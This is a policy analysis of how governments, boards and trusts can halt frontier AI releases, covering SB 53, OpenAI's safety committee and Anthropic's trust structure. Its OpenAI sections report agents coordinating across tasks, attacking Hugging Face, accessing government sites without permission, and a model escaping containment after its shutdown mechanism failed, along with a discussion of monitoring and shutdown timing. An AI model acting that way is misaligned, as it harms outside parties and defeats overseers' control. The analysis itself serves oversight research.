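SB 53 applies most of its duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can fine a company for breaking these rules but can't refuse a release. For any company above the revenue threshold, the maximum fine for one violation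 is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

The law's protection for whistleblowers may matter more than its fines. If an employee responsible for safety risks reasonably believes that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, the company can't punish them for reporting it to the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager able to deal with it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The protection doesn't cover every engineer who might notice a danger, but an official could learn from a report about a dangerous training run while it is still under way. The official would need some other legal power to stop the run. California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and let the attorney general ask a court to intervene,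 but the governor vetoed it.

New York's law changed in a similar way. The version that legislators passed in 2025 also banned releases that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. Companies will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

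Of these governments, the European Commission has the strongest formal powers over general-purpose models. It can demand documents and access to a model for evaluation. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or take it off the market, and it can fine the company for refusing. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger, so a company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined $1.5 billion. The Commission can act before anyone gets hurt, but a company doesn't need its permission to release a model. It also has little power over models used only by the developer's own staff.

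No American statute gives the federal government a comparable general power. In early May 2026 the White House was reportedly considering an order on testing models before release. *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026) is a statement welcoming this as recognition that large technology companies can't regulate themselves. The June executive order did not authorise mandatory clearance. When the government acted against Claude Fable 5 that month, it used export controls, which are meant to restrict foreign access.

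In September, Trump and the heads of AI companies signed a safety accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). The accord creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), so on its own it gives the government no way to enforce a refusal.

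The government may be doing more than this in private. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) says the National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and the administration has "rejected or pulled back" several. He doesn't name the models or give a legal basis. If he is right, outcomes have changed without a public law, but outsiders can't check whether the refusals were justified.

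### Amodei's proposal and Sacks's objection

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a formal power to refuse. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei suggested letting the government block training or releases. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

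A regulator with power over training could act on risks that arise before release, which none of the laws above can stop directly. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic has begun to follow some of the principles voluntarily. VandeHei and Allen report that it had recently delayed the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks. A company that would have delayed anyway gives up less by accepting a law, but the law would also bind its rivals, which would help keep risks from moving to another company.

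David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argues that large laboratories can afford the fixed costs of assessments and audits, while companies that build many small, specialised models can't. He had raised a narrower complaint in October about a draft bill that he attributed to Anthropic. In the post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. The draft used a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports him saying this is about a hundredth of what leading models use.

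The objection to the threshold is a good one. Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed number will cover more small companies every year. Congress could fix this by raising the threshold and adding a revenue test, as California did. That would answer much of the complaint about start-ups and keep the power to block dangerous training. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those people can download and alter, so a high threshold would leave some risks uncovered.

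Anthropic's support doesn't show that the proposal is a trick, since the companies with the best models, including Anthropic, would have to wait before using a new model in research. But a company that helps write the rules will know which duties it already meets and may sincerely mistake its own practices for the right standard. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but argues against leaving its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. This is a more useful form of the capture objection because it's a reason to have someone else draft the law.

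Sacks prefers product liability to an approval regime (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Companies would pay for harm after it happened. Stricter European liability rules begin to apply on December 9, 2026. Liability lets companies release safe products without waiting for an official's approval, but it deters a company only up to the amount the company can pay. If a release has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion. A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most a tenth of the damages, so its expected cost is only $1 billion and it may go ahead when it shouldn't.

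Neither approach is about to become federal law. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reports that American legislation has largely stalled, although Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, have shown more interest in it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares slow political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. A regulator with standing powers could act faster than a legislature, but the legislature has to create it first.

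### The NSA's request to pause cryptography research

In 2026 AI models began to find mathematical weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their discoveries to the US government. The NSA then asked companies to pause this research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two anonymous sources, says that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all did. Anthropic had been holding back such work since October, according to one source, and Google's had nearly stopped in November. A day before the report, VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied.

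Nobody has publicly identified an order requiring them to stop. The NSA has also proposed rules under which researchers would need security clearances and the agency would see important findings first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Sam Altman said the government was right to decide how companies conduct such sensitive work.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) defended testing models for these abilities, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. The companies said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, but they did not announce a pause in the statement. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that they were also restricting access to cryptographic research.

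The request probably changed what the companies did. Geo News reports that the pause frustrated researchers, which suggests that at least some of the work would otherwise have continued. But the managers, who had reported the weaknesses themselves, may have shared the NSA's worries. A government that can write stricter rules or restrict a company's exports can also get its way without a binding order. It would be hard to tell from outside whether the companies paused because they agreed or because they felt pressured.

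The NSA met the first three conditions fairly well. It had its own reasons to want a pause, expert mathematicians who could judge the findings, and notice while the research was still going on. We don't know whether it could have enforced a refusal, because no company is known to have tested it.

The pause could also do harm. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead. One source said Anthropic lost nearly two months and noted estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. If both figures are right, the pause used up almost two-thirds of the American lead in this kind of work.

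The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks other countries' codes as well as helping to protect American ones. If it saw each new weakness first, it could keep the weakness secret and use it for spying. So far its public conduct has favoured defence. On December 2 it urged a faster move to encryption without these weaknesses, and VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected.

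## OpenAI: the 2023 board and the later safety committee

OpenAI has twice given people outside its management the power to overrule its chief executive. In November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman, then reinstated him within days. The Safety and Security Committee has a narrower power. In October 2025, OpenAI promised to preserve that power in agreements with two state attorneys general.

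### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

The 2023 board had almost complete legal authority. OpenAI sold its products through a commercial subsidiary, which the nonprofit's directors controlled. They chose their own successors, and investors could not remove them. Their duty was to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. They could dismiss Altman or order him to delay a model.

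Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held two of the six seats. The other directors were the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, Natasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On November 17, those four dismissed Altman. In a public statement quoted by Stokel-Walker, the board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The statement gave no examples, so employees and investors had little basis for judging the decision.

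More of the reasons came out in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit went to trial. The local news site Piedmont Exedra reports that McCauley cited Altman's resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from OpenAI's senior managers. She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reports that Toner blamed a "pattern of behavior" rather than any single act. She was not surprised to learn of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, because she was used to the board not knowing much. She concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company.

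The most specific allegation concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced 11 days before the dismissal. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo claimed that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid as an expert witness, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But Schizer assumed that Molo's account was true. The jury never decided whether it was, because it found that Musk had sued too late.

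Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, made a point similar to Schizer's. She didn't consider the model she was discussing a huge risk in itself, but she said the company needed reliable safety processes in place before its technology became more powerful, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Altman rejected the attacks on his character. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he testified, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

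### Whether the dismissal was about safety

After Altman's return, OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his dismissal. The firm finished in March 2024 and concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings.

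This counts against the popular story that cautious directors tried to stop a dangerous model. Fried and Reiter still think the directors acted at least partly because they believed the safety mission required it. The two accounts are compatible, because directors who depend on a chief executive for their facts can't easily separate trust from safety. If they suspect he would hide a skipped review, they don't know which launches are dangerous, and replacing him may be their best hope of finding out about the next dangerous launch.

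The board clearly met the first of the four conditions in choosing the chief executive. The outside directors owned no shares in the company and were willing to put its value at risk. It is harder to say whether they would have refused a particular model, because there is no public record of them trying to.

They did much worse on information. If Molo's allegation is correct, managers released GPT-4 Turbo before the board could have known anything was wrong with the process. Even the strongest veto over releases could not have helped, because nobody would have told the directors that they had reason to use it.

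The directors who removed Altman were able to act quickly only because they kept their plan secret. Toner said in a 2024 podcast that they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he found out. Secrecy let them reach a decision, but it also meant they had not prepared the staff, or investors such as Microsoft, to accept it.

### Five days in November

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it too, three days after voting to dismiss Altman. McCauley testified that she had heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". By November 21, OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back. Of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

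The threat worked because it changed the directors' options. They had wanted OpenAI without Altman, but if the staff left, the directors would have a nearly empty company while Altman and most of its researchers continued the same work at Microsoft, where the directors had no authority. The employees claimed in their letter that the board had told managers that destroying the company could be "consistent with the mission". That might be true if the work stopped, but it's much less plausible if the work moved to Microsoft.

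A board that wanted to dismiss a popular chief executive would therefore need some support among the employees who could leave with him. A written account of the skipped review, if there was one, might have persuaded some of the safety researchers. It probably wouldn't have persuaded everyone, since many employees were about to sell shares at a price that depended on the company surviving.

Fried and Reiter, who count this episode as "double trouble", note that the researchers who seemed most concerned about safety eventually left, some to start companies that could compete with OpenAI. The dismissal probably contributed, but was not the only reason they left. Campbell, who left after OpenAI told her in 2024 that it was dissolving her team, testified that the company had been shifting from research to commercial products. She also worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety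 experience" as the old ones.

There's no public evidence that Altman's dismissal stopped or altered a dangerous act. It changed who sat on the board, and every later director saw what might happen to a board that challenged him. A director who remembers those five days may not object to something she would otherwise have opposed.

### The agreements with Delaware and California

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control and have the nonprofit run charitable projects instead. Because OpenAI had started as a charity, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could challenge the plan. After months of negotiation with them, OpenAI completed a restructuring on October 28, 2025 that kept some of the nonprofit's powers.

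The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appoints all the directors of the commercial company. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the other commitments. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Directors of other public benefit corporations only have to balance the two. Because the mission includes spreading the benefits of AI, a director who follows this rule may still approve some risky releases.

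The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the foundation and oversees how the company develops and deploys models. It can halt a release that the company's own policy would permit. This power is important because a committee limited to checking compliance could do nothing about a danger the company had not foreseen when it wrote the policy.

The limits of these powers are less clear. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) notes that the powers must be consistent with the committee's earlier practice, which OpenAI apparently set out in an unpublished document from September 2024. Public documents show that the committee can halt a release, but not whether it can halt a training run or an internal test.

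Several parties could respond if the company ignored the committee, or if the committee itself became too lenient:

| Who | What they can do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Enforce its contractual right to approve safety and security decisions, and replace the company's directors | Most of its directors are also the company's directors |
| Attorneys general | Enforce the agreements, and the foundation directors' duty to the mission | They have to learn about the decision first |
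| Shareholders | Remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in a year | They may want less caution, not more |
| Members of the public | Ask an attorney general to act | They can't force one to |

The shareholders' power to remove directors is limited. The foundation held 26 per cent of the company's shares at the restructuring. If those shares count towards the vote and the foundation opposes a removal, about 90 per cent of the other shares would have to support it. A director whom the shareholders removed from the company's board could still keep a seat at the foundation and on the committee. In this respect the committee is better protected than Ben & Jerry's directors turned out to be.

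The attorneys general are the only enforcers in the table who are outside OpenAI and have no money at stake. Under the agreements, senior executives must be available to meet the attorneys general's staff at least every quarter, and members of one of the foundation's committees must be available twice a year. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". In principle, an attorney general could sue if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. But a company could prepare and release a model between two quarterly meetings, so the threat of a lawsuit probably matters more than the chance of filing one in time to stop a release.

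### The people on the committee

Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. He sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, although he may attend the company's board meetings. When O'Brien interviewed him for *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (2025), the committee had four members, and the other three sat on both boards. Altman was a member of the committee until 2024.

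Directors who sit on both boards have to promote the company's commercial success in one meeting and judge its safety in another. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in that position "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two more directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Not For Private Gain points out that both run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

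The foundation also held shares worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, so a delayed release that cut the company's value by 1 per cent would have cost the foundation about $2 billion. It will receive more shares if the company's share price grows at least tenfold within 15 years. The directors do not personally receive any of this. Still, a director who imagines what $2 billion could do for medical research may feel some of an ordinary shareholder's reluctance to delay a release, and feel less guilty about it.

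The agreements gave OpenAI a year to add a second director who would serve only on the foundation's board. On September 9, 2026, with less than two months left, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano announced that he was joining that board and the committee. Years earlier, while working at OpenAI, he had helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board.

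In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. He called these subjective estimates, not the output of a model. He doesn't think the industry, OpenAI included, is on course to make the risk acceptable, and he wants developers to slow down where necessary. Someone with these beliefs would surely refuse some things that a typical executive would approve. But he is one member of a committee, and OpenAI hasn't published how the committee's members vote.

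He also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That standard is sensible but hard to apply to the committee he joined, because its proceedings are confidential.

### The order of decision and the two delays

For a new model, OpenAI's staff write one report on what it can do and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group reviews both and makes a recommendation, which Altman or his delegate accepts or rejects. Finally, the decision goes to the Safety and Security Committee.

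The committee can stop a release but can't order one, so it can make OpenAI more cautious but can't overrule Altman if he wrongly holds back a useful model. It also reviews models last, when the advisory group and Altman may already have decided that a model is safe. To stop the release, the committee's members would then have to disagree with people who know the model far better than they do.

On May 12, 2026, Kolter testified about the two formally requested delays. He also described other delays, which followed requests for more information before the committee's final review. These may be more revealing, because if a question from the committee holds up a launch, managers are in practice waiting for its approval, regardless of the terms of the unpublished contract.

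We don't know which two models he meant, how long the delays lasted, or whether managers would have waited anyway. Some or all of the delays may predate the October 2025 agreements, because the committee had existed for more than a year by then. Shortly after the agreements, Kolter told O'Brien that they largely confirmed powers the committee already had, and he declined to say whether it had ever used them. His testimony is therefore evidence about the committee, but not necessarily about what the attorneys general achieved.

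His description would fit both a one-week delay to finish paperwork and a three-month delay to fix a dangerous flaw. Publishing the original release dates, with a sentence on what the committee had asked for, seems unlikely to endanger anyone once the models are public.

### What the committee can find out

Kolter has a right to the information that the company's directors regularly receive, and to anything else they receive about safety and security. How much he learns through this right depends on what managers tell the directors. In 2023 the directors complained that managers had not told them enough. If that happened again, the right would give Kolter little information too.

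The foundation can also get access to the company's models and employees, which would let the committee investigate for itself if it had the staff. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the company, although it has hired people to give away money. The committee's members are part-time. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

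OpenAI has a large safety staff, about 200 people according to Kolter's testimony (Lopatto and Field, 2026). But they work for the company's managers, so their findings reach the committee through the organisation it is supposed to check. Since November, outside assessors have been able to take some concerns directly to the committee, which should help a little. A few full-time investigators who answered only to the committee would probably help more.

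### The Hugging Face incident

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested the oversight of work that the company had not planned to release to anyone. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the main events from OpenAI's own disclosures and other public sources:

| Date in 2026 | What happened, or what OpenAI decided |
|---|---|
| May | Staff notice agents on separate tasks exchanging messages, but don't understand the significance |
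| June 27 | Staff link suspicious activity to a test, and advise that stopping it is not required |
| July 4 | Agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI then repairs |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its tests of hacking ability |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses that someone has attacked it |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

The ten days from June 27 to July 7 were probably the best opportunity to prevent the attack, and even a part-time committee could have held a call in that time. An order to keep the tests closed until someone had explained the agents' behaviour would have delayed some of OpenAI's research, but it might have spared Hugging Face entirely.

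Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. Not For Private Gain says the public doesn't know whether the committee played any role in these decisions or had been told about earlier failures to contain models. If managers didn't tell the committee, a rule requiring them to report such failures within a day would be a good fix. If the committee knew and let the tests continue, it needs better judgement or different members, and faster reports wouldn't help.

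A third possibility is that the committee knew and was worried but wasn't sure it had the authority to stop an internal test. The agreements let it oversee model development, which plainly includes testing, but they mention halting only the release of a model or system. A committee member and a manager could read that provision differently, which would be a problem if they found out only during an incident.

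Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided the attack. It quotes an employee who admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", and notes that OpenAI's systems for monitoring models' reasoning did not run on these tests. It says the incident raises doubts about whether the company's directors are putting the mission first, as the agreements require. The group opposed the restructuring from the start, but it rates OpenAI as compliant on the committee's power to require safety measures, because of Kolter's testimony.

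OpenAI's own explanation, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), is that it had concentrated its monitoring on models staff were already using and on its most advanced training runs, because it considered those the most dangerous. After the incident, it immediately paused research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then let them resume one at a time under stricter controls. OpenAI has called the attack a potential "warning shot" and says the committee will oversee its investigation.

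This explains fairly well why the monitoring missed the agents. It doesn't explain the advice of June 27, because by then staff had noticed the suspicious behaviour and traced it to the test. Somebody had the relevant facts and decided that they didn't justify stopping. An independent decision-maker might have disagreed, but only if the question had reached them.

The committee's investigation also depends on employees who are willing to talk. In October, three members of OpenAI's safety staff, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote to the committee a week after the company dismissed them. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warn that the way the company handled their dismissals has made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work openly with outside experts. They deny being the source of a leak to the press.

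The letter gives only one side of an employment dispute, and the company may have had good reasons for the dismissals. Either way, the effect on the committee could be much the same. An engineer who doesn't know which conversations are now forbidden will probably have fewer conversations, and the committee has no staff of its own to notice what she leaves out.

### The pauses of August and September

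On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It was also holding back its largest planned training run, and many jobs involving Astra could not resume until they met stricter security rules. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, 2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that the company moved resources towards safety. OpenAI restarted the largest run on August 28.

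OpenAI didn't say who ordered the pause. Its announcement attributes the decision only to "we" and doesn't mention the committee. The most natural reading is that managers ordered it, perhaps because their own policy, the Preparedness Framework, required it. Under that policy, a model that reaches the "Critical" level needs adequate safeguards even during development, and on August 7 OpenAI had decided that Astra might have reached that level in hacking.

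But the dates don't quite fit that explanation. If the two weeks were over by August 18, the pause began no later than August 4, before the finding about Astra. Managers may have acted on early evidence, or because of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to that incident specifically, but in its announcement it named the incident as one of two developments behind its concern.

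The pause is useful evidence of what OpenAI's managers do when nobody is known to have overruled them. They stopped some valuable work and accepted what the company called great cost and delays to its research. They may have acted partly because they expected the committee or an attorney general to demand a pause, but no public document shows this.

The pause also affected only one company. Anthropic argued that its own safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

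TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on September 20 an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment, and that the mechanism meant to shut it down failed. OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, a broader stop than the one in August.

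On September 28, during that pause, OpenAI announced that it was delaying its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the company's own researchers had raised the security concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

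There's no evidence that Christiano, who had joined the committee less than three weeks earlier, contributed to the delay. OpenAI attributed the delay to its researchers, and might well have made the same decision with the old committee or with none. But if the committee did ask for the delay, the public record would look the same, since its earlier requests became known only because a lawyer asked Kolter about them in court.

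### Stopping a job in 35 seconds

OpenAI has since built a faster way to shut models down. Its *Control Room* describes a central system connected to every research job in which a model produces output. Once someone decides to stop or pause a job, the system halts the model's output within 35 seconds. It can keep working when other systems fail, and if it fails, the models stop. This last feature matters because the shutdown mechanism failed in September and the model did not stop.

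The 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to shut the model down. Under the monitoring rules that OpenAI published in August, it aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then had up to 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If each step took the full time, about an hour would pass before the model stopped, and the shutdown would account for about 1 per cent of it. Sending the alert within ten minutes would save 20 minutes, while making the shutdown twice as fast would save about 17 seconds.

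The August rules do put the burden of proof in the right place, because the teams are supposed to pause the job unless they can show conclusively within the half-hour that the alert is false. On the night before the *Challenger* launch, by contrast, doubt counted in favour of going ahead. On June 27, too, OpenAI's staff apparently needed a reason to stop the test and didn't think they had one.

Employees make all these decisions. That is hard to avoid when there is only an hour to act, but the committee would have time to approve a restart. OpenAI's account of the August pause describes how jobs could resume once they met its new security requirements, but it describes no role for the committee in deciding whether they had.

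## Anthropic: the trust, the founders and the board

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the company's directors and relies on them to restrain the managers. The trust can't halt a release itself, as OpenAI's safety committee can, so a trustee who thinks a model is too dangerous to release has to persuade those directors or replace them.

### Who votes for what

When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it adopted a charter with five classes of stock. The preliminary prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes them as follows:

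| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The trust | Electing and removing most of the directors | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, including the other directors, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | The same general matters, with 49.9% of the votes | Yes |
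| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |

The board has seven seats. The trust elects four directors and the general vote elects three, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026). The founders' single share outvotes everyone else in the general vote, so they can fill those three seats alone. Amazon and Google together own 28 per cent of the company but have no say in who fills them. The trust needs additional approval to fill one of its four seats. If the founders or managers could withhold that approval, the trust could freely fill only three seats, which is not a majority.

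The founders can keep control after giving away most of their wealth. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their Anthropic shares. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts their holdings at about 240 million ordinary shares each, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. If delaying a release cut the share price by 1 per cent, each founder would lose about $200 million now, but only $40 million after the gift. They may therefore become a little more willing to delay a release as they give their shares away.

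If no majority of the founders agrees on how to use their special share, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the board will then split into three groups of directors with three-year terms. This should slow down any investor who wants to take over.

Anthropic justifies this arrangement by saying that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The arrangement does block the bidder in Hart and Zingales's argument, who buys a company to drop its restraint, because nobody can buy a majority of the votes on the stock market. But Dario Amodei is the chief executive and his sister, Daniela Amodei, is the president, so managers whom the board is supposed to oversee help elect three of its members.

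In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described a plan to use employee shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. The board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, can also send certain decisions of the trust to an employee vote. Nasdaq normally requires the members of this committee to be independent directors, but it exempts a company if one shareholder controls the board, as the trust does at Anthropic. The trust's control of the board therefore allows an executive to sit on the committee that can send the trust's decisions to an employee vote.

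### What is public about the trust

Shortly before Anthropic filed its prospectus, a Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), called the trust opaque. It reported that the trust could block important decisions under terms Anthropic had not disclosed. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) identified two important private documents, the trust agreement and a voting agreement. The trust had apparently signed the voting agreement, which might oblige it to choose directors in a particular way.

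According to the prospectus, the trust has places for five trustees, who serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They elect new trustees by majority vote after notifying the nominating committee. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing also denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. That seems to rule out a direct veto over a release, despite what earlier reports suggested.

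Anthropic doesn't publish the trustees' votes or their advice on particular models. Managers may bring bad news to trustees sooner if they know the conversation will stay private, which is some reason to withhold these records but a much weaker reason to withhold the rules themselves. Outsiders can't judge how secure the trust is without the exact terms on which others can overrule it, and loops reasonably asked the company to publish both agreements in full.

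### A disagreement over a release

Suppose that Anthropic's managers plan to release a powerful model in three weeks, and that the trustees want another two months of testing.

The trustees first have to hear about the plan. Anthropic's safety policy now requires the company to brief them regularly. Before the offering, its certificate of incorporation also required it to warn the trust about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. But selling access to a model on its own servers isn't obviously a transfer, so this rule may not cover an ordinary launch. If the next briefing falls late, the trustees' three weeks could easily shrink to a few days.

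They can then advise the managers to wait. If the managers refuse, the trustees can take their concerns to the directors they elected. Two of those directors, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee, so they would be the natural people to ask. Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis and Liddell is a former White House official. Both would have to decide for themselves rather than follow the trustees' orders, because directors owe their duty to the company and its public purpose.

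No known document reserves the release decision for the board. Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy left deployment decisions to the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board of a Delaware company has general authority over it, so Anthropic's directors could still order the managers to stop. The release therefore probably goes ahead unless a majority of directors objects.

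If the founders' three directors support the release, all four of the trust's directors must oppose it to block it. If each of the four has an 80 per cent chance of siding with the trustees, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. With one of their seats empty, they can at most tie the vote three to three, and a motion to stop the release would fail. Even if the managers needed the board's approval, a tie might not block the release, because the chief executive could usually break ties under the certificate that applied before the offering.

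The trustees could respond by removing directors who voted for the release. They hold the only share that elects those directors, so removing one might take just a few days, but finding a good successor takes much longer. Until they do, each removal makes their position worse:

| State of the board | Trust's directors | Other directors |
|---|---|---|
| All seats filled | 4 | 3 |
| Trust removes one director | 3 | 3 |
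| Trust removes two directors | 2 | 3 |

The trustees therefore need replacements ready before they dismiss anyone. One seat that the trust fills became vacant in May 2026 and was still empty on October 7, about five months later. If a replacement took that long, the public would have been using the disputed model for months before the new director's first meeting.

Even then, the nominating committee might be able to refer the change to an employee vote, depending on which of the trust's decisions the rule covers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Many employees own shares that would gain value from a successful release, but some joined because they worry about AI and so might well support the trustees. A vote would at least give staff an orderly way to disagree, unlike the threatened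 walkout at OpenAI in 2023.

On this path the trustees probably fail to stop the release, unless their directors already agree with them. Their strongest threat, which takes longer, is to fill the board with determined people who could dismiss the chief executive. A chief executive who foresees this may accept two more months of testing rather than start the fight. How seriously he takes the threat depends on whether he expects the dismissal to last.

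### The shareholder override

Before the offering, Anthropic's shareholders could reportedly change or end the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, with 85 per cent of the votes. Jesse Fried and his co-author Reiter argue, according to Fortune (2026), that Anthropic has a better structure than OpenAI because a large majority of investors can terminate the trust. They think this override doesn't remove the tension between profit and mission, but it gives investors a way out if the trustees badly misuse their power. That may make people more willing to finance a company with such a trust.

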